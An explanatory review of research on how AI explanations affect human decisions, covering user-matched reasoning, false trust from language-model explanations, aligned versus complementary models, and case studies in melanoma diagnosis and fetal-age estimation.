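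They also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AIs, telling them to assume that all three were equally accurate. The first did not explain how it reached its answers. The other two explained themselves accurately, but the "machine-reasoning" AI's reasoning could feel foreign, while the "human-reasoning" AI approached problems as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI. When the survey listed 16 specific uses, however, a clear majority preferred it for only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Respondents leaned toward machine-reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud.

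Respondents preferred human-reasoning AI mostly for uses that depend on judgements about what is right or fair. The survey therefore gives less support for matching explanations to users on tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating a fetus's age. Its descriptions of the AI were also slanted, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. Some respondents said they preferred human-reasoning AI because they wanted to know how it had reached its conclusion, but the machine-reasoning AI's explanation would also have included this.

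A ranking exercise gives better evidence. Respondents ranked six AIs for allocating kidneys and for controlling a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. They generally ranked an AI that reasoned like a human above one that reasoned like a machine, even when they could modify only the machine-like one and both were easy to understand. This suggests that people value reasoning similar to their own for its own sake, and will give up some control to get it. But these are stated preferences, and the exercise assumed that the AIs were equally accurate, which removes the main reason to accept unfamiliar reasoning.

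Respondents also wanted an AI to correct the errors they were prone to make, which is hard to do while copying their reasoning. Keswani and colleagues propose matching the reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. They give the example of a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They would show her the conflict and ask her whether to change the model or her decisions.

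An explanation may not have to match its users exactly. In cited research, military medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did, but often not to a colleague who put patients from their own group first.

The paper lists several exceptions. A large advantage in accuracy can justify choosing an AI that reasons differently from people. People may not care how an AI predicts the weather, and some distrust human reasoning altogether. An unfamiliar approach can also catch errors that people miss. Keswani and colleagues reject some critics' view that human-like reasoning must make AI less accurate. They see no principled reason for it to do so, and they say early attempts have not always lost accuracy. Their reply is plausible where people already use all the useful evidence, but when a model has found a good cue that people overlook, limiting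 it to the cues people use will usually make it less accurate.

### Familiar reasons for wrong answers

The main danger of matching an explanation to its users is that a familiar explanation may persuade them when the model is wrong. People found about 60% of explanations for wrong image classifications convincing, even though nobody had tailored the explanations. Three experiments tested how people respond to plausible written explanations, but they are indirect evidence about matching because none measured how well the explanations matched a person's own reasoning.

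Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check the answers on their own. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

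The study compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Each of the other four also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answers that were wrong | Found explanation helpful |
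|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, it was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by about 14.

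Arguments for and against gave the best results. The researchers say this was the only format that improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones, but summaries also improved both, though by less. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants rated one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but a different model had written those arguments from only the question and the answer, without access to R1's reasoning. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer, but even so, their sense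 of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested persuasive wording. Its 320 participants each made 20 decisions about whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

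The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely more on the AI and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance rose significantly only with neutral explanations (p = 0.03) and seemed to taper off with the most persuasive ones, perhaps because people discounted the exaggerated language. The rise in reliance on wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, designers should worry less about overtly persuasive explanations than about ones that merely sound reasonable, as a well-matched one would.

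Plausible explanations did not make people follow an AI more in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment by the team that hid an instruction inside an explanation. The researchers asked 80 people to guess whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then reviewed their guesses with the help of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw bogus explanations, in which ChatGPT justified each prediction with a line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random.

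Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. But people who saw explanations reported more trust, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Neither difference was significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. On average, both groups adopted the AI's answer in 8% of disagreements, so the experiment is weak evidence that bogus explanations reduce reliance. It is better evidence that people can miss obvious signs of a false explanation. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics, yet some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery and nobody pointed out the contradiction.

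These experiments show that people can find an explanation convincing even when it has little or no connection to the model's reasoning. Their results are less consistent on whether this harms decisions. The clearest harm is still to the lay people judging moles. When the AI was wrong, written explanations misled them further.

### Agreement and complementarity

A model that reasons as its users do may also make the same mistakes, so it would add little to their own judgment. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) analyse a related trade-off for predictions. They call a model aligned if it agrees with people on cases where those people feel confident, and complementary if it is right on cases where people are unsure.

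Their analysis assumes that people ignore the AI when they are confident. When unsure, they follow it with probability r, which equals how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. This gives

accuracy when unsure = r × m + (1 − r) × h

where m is the AI's accuracy on those cases and h is the person's own accuracy on them.

Suppose a sonographer is confident about half of her scans and right on 90% of those, but right on only 50% of the rest. These invented models would affect her accuracy as follows:

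| Model | Agrees with her when she is confident (r) | Right when she is unsure (m) | Her accuracy on all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 50% | 90% | 80.0% |
| Aligned | 95% | 60% | 74.8% |
| Compromise | 75% | 80% | 81.3% |
| Separate models for the two kinds of scan | 95% | 90% | 89.0% |

The complementary model gives excellent advice on the difficult scans, but she ignores half of it because the model contradicts her on the scans she finds easy. She nearly always follows the aligned model, but it adds little to her own judgment.

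Amin and colleagues prove that agreement gets more expensive as a single model becomes more aligned. The loss on unsure cases for each unit of agreement gained is at least proportional to

(1 ÷ (2α − 1)) × (distance to the best complementary model ÷ distance to the best aligned model)

where α is the person's accuracy when confident, and the distances are between the models' parameters. As the model approaches the best aligned model, the second distance shrinks toward zero and the cost grows without limit. The cost also grows as α falls toward 0.5, because agreeing with someone whose confident answers are little better than guesses has little to do with being right.

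The proof assumes a simple type of model and applies where the two goals pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. A more flexible model could learn to treat the two kinds of case differently, so the proof does not establish a limit on AI in general.

The proposed remedy is to train two models. One learns to predict people's judgements, with most weight on cases where people are confident. The other learns the correct answers, with most weight on cases where people are unsure. The system can't observe how confident its user is, so for each case it shows the prediction of whichever model is more confident.

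Amin and colleagues tested this only in simulations. The first used invented college applicants, and the second used 500 photographs of dogs and everyday objects, with 4,644 labels supplied by people. The researchers used these labels to estimate people's errors and confidence, then simulated how people would respond to advice, using the same assumptions about reliance that had guided the design. On the photographs, the simulated people were 65.1% accurate without advice.

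| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of simulated people with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The aligned model made the simulated people less accurate than they were alone. The two-model system gave the best joint result, but it was also by far the most accurate AI, so the gain may come as much from better predictions as from greater trust. Its simulated users would have done even better if they had always accepted its answers.

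The system would also earn trust in a questionable way. The aligned model repeats people's confident judgements, including the wrong ones, and this agreement persuades them to follow the complementary model. The repetition does no harm in the simulation because simulated people ignore the AI when they are confident. But a real sonographer might become more confident in a wrong judgement after seeing the AI repeat it.

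### Sharing reasons without sharing the conclusion

A designer might avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a model whose decisions differ from its users' decisions and explaining it in terms they accept. Park and colleagues provide some evidence that people would welcome this. Their participants chose the chatbot that argued from a participant's own values for the opposite decision 40% of the time, statistically significantly more often than either of the other two chatbots (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002).

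But the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from a 21-item questionnaire about values, rather than asking what they would do. Someone who values caring for others above achievement might still want to skip a friend's party and prepare for work. Some participants may therefore have picked the "opposing" advisor because its advice matched what they would do.

The preference weakened when participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the chatbots would recommend. No chatbot was reliably preferred for these tasks. Refusals rose from 12% for consulting a chatbot to 38% for letting one act. Both questions used the same six tasks, so the rise probably reflects reluctance to give an AI more autonomy. Refusals to let a chatbot draft a message were 27%, but those questions used different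 situations.

Among participants who would let a chatbot act for them, choices were split almost evenly between the three options, which does not fit well with the argument that matching makes people willing to delegate. But these preferences were hypothetical, and they are not evidence about whether giving people matching reasons improves their decisions.

### When to remove a mismatch and when to keep it

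If an explanation is faithful, unfamiliar reasons can help users spot errors. The AI that judges whether wounds are infected is right 85% of the time. Suppose it gives reasons that nurses recognise for 80% of its right predictions but only 30% of its wrong ones. A prediction with familiar reasons is then right 94% of the time, and one with unfamiliar reasons 62%. If a designer rewrites every explanation to sound familiar, the nurses can no longer tell which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

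Unfamiliar reasons do not always justify rejecting a prediction, though. The nurses should override the AI only when they would be more accurate alone. If their usual accuracy of 65% holds for these cases, overriding the AI would improve accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Whether an explanation should match the way its users decide depends on what evidence the model uses and how well that evidence works. These conditions follow from the arguments above, but nobody has tested them as a decision rule.

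| What the designer finds | What the mismatch is | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the users' own cues, but the explanation doesn't show this | A defect in the explanation | Match it, since the familiar explanation is also the faithful one |
| The model uses other evidence, and does worse than users alone when it depends on that evidence | A justified warning | Keep it visible until someone fixes the model |
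| The model uses other evidence, and does better than users alone, including on data from other places | New information | Keep it, and show users why the evidence is relevant |
| The decision depends on values, and users reject the model's reason as unfair | A defect in the model | Change the model or keep the decision with people |

A designer can check whether the model uses one of the users' cues by changing that cue in the input and seeing whether the prediction changes as users would expect. It is harder to tell whether the model is using poor evidence or new information, because a model that relies on poor evidence can still do well on ordinary tests. The text classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" did well on held-out documents because those words were correlated with the right answer there too. The designer needs to test the model on cases from another hospital, machine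 or period, where an accidental correlation is less likely to hold.

The sonographers' model was much more accurate than they were on the study's images, so its odd explanations are less likely to have been a good reason to distrust it. But nobody has established which features the model used to make its matches. Its explanations may have obscured evidence that sonographers already use, or pointed to something in the scans that they overlook.

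## Correcting the explanation or leaving it out

A designer who finds a harmful mismatch can train users to read the explanation, restate it in their terms, let them correct it, explain how the model's answer differs from the one they were likely to give, or remove the explanation. These remedies are listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest. For prototype models, the designer could also retrain the model on people's similarity judgements.

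### Training users to read the explanation

Training users changes neither the model nor the display, so it suits an explanation that is faithful to the model but unfamiliar to them. Nicolson and colleagues suggest training as one way to make clinicians' responses more consistent. Their participants had written instructions and demonstration videos, but some still found the explanations confusing. Practice on cases with known answers might have helped more.

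Nobody appears to have compared trained and untrained users of prototype explanations. The closest evidence comes from the students looking for camouflaged soldiers, who trusted an aid more once they knew why it made mistakes.

A short course could explain to the sonographers why the model sometimes matches a forehead to the back of another skull. It should also show how often the model is right when it does this, so that sonographers don't learn to excuse matches that should worry them. Training can't help someone who already understands the method and thinks it is a bad way to judge age.

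### Restating the explanation in users' terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the most thorough attempt to give clinicians familiar reasons, a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with features from a list of established ones, such as "grey patterns", and marked where each appeared. A neural network learned to detect these features, and training penalised it for attending to regions the dermatologists had not marked. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features.

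The display names the features and outlines them on the image. The researchers avoided coloured heatmaps because the dermatologists they consulted said the colours hid the lesion. The system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so restricting it to features that people use did not measurably reduce accuracy here.

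The researchers then tested the system on 116 clinicians. Each diagnosed the same images without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and the explanation, with at least two weeks between rounds.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | With explanation | p, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
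| Agreed when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 | < 0.0001 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 | < 0.0001 |

Explanations raised trust and confidence but made no clear difference to accuracy. Of the 116 clinicians, 52 became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate, and 30 did not change. The paper reports that trust rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, which sounds like more than the rise in its average ratings, about 0.2 points for trust and 0.3 for confidence. The percentages are probably averages of the percentage change in rating on each image, where a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%.

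To find out whether familiar reasons earned more trust, the researchers compared the features each clinician had chosen without AI with those the system detected:

overlap = 2 × shared features ÷ (features the clinician chose + features the system detected)

If a clinician chooses two features and the system detects two, with one in common, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. A designer can't expect one explanation to match every user much better than the users match one another.

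When clinicians and the system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.09. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles. The system's usual reason for diagnosing a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, and many participants disagreed with that reason. The researchers suggest this disagreement may explain why the correlation did not hold for moles.

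Even for melanomas, overlap accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The study also didn't test explanations with unfamiliar reasons, so trust could have risen overall because people were given any explanation. Everyone saw the explanations last, as in the sonographer study.

A later experiment by an overlapping team found a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked dermatologists' eyes as they diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis and, at least two weeks later, the same images with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

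The AI was more accurate than in the first experiment, the display showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. Chanda and colleagues think these changes may account for the better result. But participants again saw the explanations last, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity with the images or the task. Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw explanations. This suggests they examined those cases more closely, but it can't show whether they were checking the AI's reasons or the lesion itself.

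Some users may find whole past cases more natural than a list of features. The EEG model that Barnett and colleagues tested showed each new recording beside a similar one with a known label, plus a bar chart of the model's predictions. This format plausibly suits the task because the categories are patterns in the shape of the waves, which a reader can compare by eye.

The results fit that idea, but the study couldn't test it because it had no prediction-only condition. Users agreed with each other on 62% of recordings with the AI's help, up from 47% without it, though they took 32 seconds per recording instead of 25. All seven users who answered a survey thought the AI session had improved their ability to identify the patterns. But the users weren't experts, so they may have had few habits of their own that the comparisons could contradict.

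### When the restated reasons are not the model's

The main danger of restating an explanation is that it may become a plausible account of reasoning the model did not follow. The two melanoma systems illustrate this risk. In the 2024 version, a fixed rule determined the diagnosis from the listed features. The 2025 version predicts the diagnosis and the features separately, which let the researchers train it on images without annotated features and helped it diagnose new cases. But this design does not guarantee that the displayed features led to the diagnosis. The two outputs may well be related, since they come from the same network, but a designer would have to test whether changing a feature changes the diagnosis.

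Developers of expert systems, which applied rules written by people, faced the same choice decades ago. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. When users asked why they had to enter a piece of information, the program displayed the rule it was applying. These explanations were faithful but often not very useful. For example, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth.

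William Clancey found this out when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules also didn't state the strategy behind a diagnosis, such as which possibilities to consider first, because MYCIN's developers had left it implicit in the rules' order and wording. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts. Because NEOMYCIN used this stored strategy to make diagnoses, it could cite the strategy in its explanations.

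In 1992, Michael Wick and William Thompson took the opposite approach, using a second program to explain an expert system's conclusion with knowledge the expert system itself might not have used. They pointed out that human experts also tend to reconstruct an argument for their listener instead of retracing every step. This can produce a clearer case for the conclusion, but that case may be sound even when the system reasoned badly.

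A language model that writes reasons for another model's prediction is a modern version of Wick and Thompson's second program. Its text may help someone understand the subject, but the display should label it as an argument for the answer, not as the predicting model's reasoning. A designer who wants familiar reasons that are also true of the model usually has to rebuild the model, as Clancey did.

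### Letting users correct the model

If a model bases its answers on concepts that its users understand, they can correct any concepts it gets wrong. A concept bottleneck model allows this because it first predicts human-defined concepts, then uses only those to reach its answer. A dermatologist who sees that the model has wrongly detected "scale" on a patch of skin can move a slider to remove it, and the diagnosis updates. In earlier tests, such models became more accurate when a computer replaced wrong concepts with the correct values.

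In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to make these corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions, and 104 lay people played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. In blackjack, the concepts were things any player would consider, such as the total of their own cards and the dealer's first card.

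People's corrections usually made the concepts more accurate but did not reliably improve the answers. Only 14 of the dermatology group's 93 slider adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who made corrections were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who made none (p = 0.46). Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the concepts differently from the participants, so a model can use the same concepts as its users without reasoning as they do.

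Corrections looked more useful when the blackjack model was less accurate. Among players who had sliders but no heatmaps, those who used the sliders with the less accurate model were 84.3% accurate, compared with 75.7% for those who did not. With the more accurate model, players who used the sliders did slightly worse than those who did not. The players chose whether to make corrections, so those who did may already have been more careful or more skilled. Across the whole blackjack study, corrections had no significant effect on accuracy, but players agreed with the model more often when they made them. The researchers warn that this extra agreement could be over-trust. People who have adjusted a model may feel that its answer is partly their own.

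Displaying the concepts without sliders may have helped more. Blackjack players who saw this display were 91.0% accurate with the more accurate model, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its recommended move. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. This is some of the better evidence for explanations in users' terms because it includes a prediction-only comparison. It is still weak, since each group had about 13 people and the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

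### Explaining why the user's likely answer is wrong

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one answer over another. It can keep the model's unfamiliar reasoning and show where that reasoning differs from the user's. Most explanations only give reasons for the model's answer, so a user who expected a different answer has to work out what she missed.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One example was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system works as follows:

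1. A scoring model based on an expert's choices recommends an exercise, such as pilates.
2. A second model, trained on lay people's choices, predicts what they would pick instead, such as resistance training.
3. The system subtracts the expert model's scores for the two exercises, one consideration at a time.
4. A language model turns the differences into a short explanation.

Suppose pilates scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle, while resistance training scores 0 and 2. The differences are +3 and −1. The explanation would be that although resistance training is better for building muscle, pilates is much better for flexibility. It would leave out anything on which the two exercises score the same.

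The experiment's 628 participants took a short test without AI, made 14 choices with or without help depending on their group, then took another short test without AI. The researchers adjusted the results for scores on the first test.

| Help during the 14 choices | Accuracy with help | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 32% |
| AI with a standard explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
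| AI with a contrast to people's likely choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| AI with a contrast to the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from contrasts with the likely choice than from standard explanations (p = 0.02). But the contrasts did not make them more accurate while they had the AI's help, or better at rejecting its mistakes. The AI was right 71% of the time, so anyone who always followed it would have been more accurate than every group. The study had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether either type of explanation helped people use the AI's advice.

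This remedy depends on predicting what the user would have said. When the contrast was with a randomly chosen exercise, the final score was 41%, and the difference from 47% was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice in this task. Lay people's choices also varied widely, so a single prediction would often have been wrong for a particular person. Asking users for their own answer first removes the need to predict it, but participants who were asked felt less competent and less free to decide.

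A contrastive explanation can also support a wrong answer. When the researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, they had it recommend an exercise that lay people would probably choose, then used the expert model's scores to justify that choice, even though the expert model had not made it. Contrastive explanations are most useful for teaching people to decide on their own, and a designer who mainly wants people to catch the model's mistakes has little reason to prefer them.

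### Showing the prediction and its accuracy instead

One sonographer wanted only proof that the algorithm was accurate, and there is a good case for leaving explanations out. In both the sonographer study and the first melanoma experiment, most of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians' accuracy rose by six points when they saw the AI's diagnoses and were told how often it correctly identified melanomas and harmless moles. Adding explanations raised accuracy by less than one more point.

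Leaving out the explanation also removes the risk that it will distract or mislead. The designer can still use explanations to look for faults in the model, such as reliance on compression or scanner settings.

The usual alternative to an explanation is a record of the model's past accuracy. A single overall figure is not enough, because a model that does well in one hospital may do worse in another. The 2025 melanoma system had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data but 76.9% on images from a separate clinic. A useful record for a fetal-age model would give the average error at each stage of pregnancy, on scans from the user's own clinic if possible, and list the kinds of scan the designers did not test.

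Even a detailed record does not show which predictions are wrong. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis still agreed with 63% of its mistakes. If users can recognise a model's mistakes from a faithful explanation, they would lose that ability if the designer removed the explanation. The prediction-only condition should therefore be the default only until a fair test shows that an explanation does better.

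The EU's AI Act may limit this choice. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Nicolson and colleagues read this as a preference for explainable AI and object that explanations can make some users perform worse. The clause does not explicitly require an explanation for every prediction. Accuracy records and training can also help people interpret an output correctly, although regulators may expect more.

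As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the date for AI in such regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the original date was August 2026 and the proposed date was December 2027, so designers of those systems should check which is in force.

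### A proposed explanation for fetal age

The sonographers' model could be redesigned around the measurements they normally take. The following is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

The new system would find the skull and the cerebellum in the scan, measure the circumference of the head and the width of the cerebellum, and look up each measurement on a growth chart. Its estimate would be a weighted average of the two ages. The sonographer would see the outline and calipers on the scan, along with a table like this one, which uses invented figures:

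| Measurement | Size | Age on the growth chart | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | 284 mm | 30.8 weeks | 0.6 |
| Width of the cerebellum | 35 mm | 29.8 weeks | 0.4 |

The estimate is 0.6 × 30.8 + 0.4 × 29.8, or 30.4 weeks. If the sonographer notices that the outline includes some of the scalp, she can pull it inward. If the circumference then falls to 275 mm, which corresponds to 29.8 weeks, the estimate also falls to 29.8 weeks. Sonographers measuring the same fetus differ most in where they place the calipers, so the display would let them check the step most likely to need it.

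This explanation would be faithful because the displayed calculation produces the estimate. The network that draws the outline would still be opaque, but a sonographer can see whether an outline follows the skull. Adding the same measurements to the existing prototype model would not make its explanation faithful, because that model does not calculate age from them.

The redesign has drawbacks. It needs scans with a reliable scale, which the screenshots in the original study did not have. An unusually small fetus will also seem younger than it is when its measurements are compared with a growth chart. The new system might be less accurate than one that uses the whole image, since Nicolson and colleagues cite evidence that whole-image models can estimate age more accurately than manual measurement.

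A designer should therefore test both models on the same new scans before choosing. If the image model is clearly better, she could show its estimate with its accuracy record and give the measurement-based estimate separately, as a second opinion. If the two estimates differ widely, the sonographer would know to measure again or look for a growth problem. The display should not present the measurements as the reasons for the image model's estimate.

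The choice also depends on who will use the tool. Where nobody normally takes measurements, staff may not be able to tell a good outline from a bad one. The estimate and its likely error would probably be more useful to them than the calipers.
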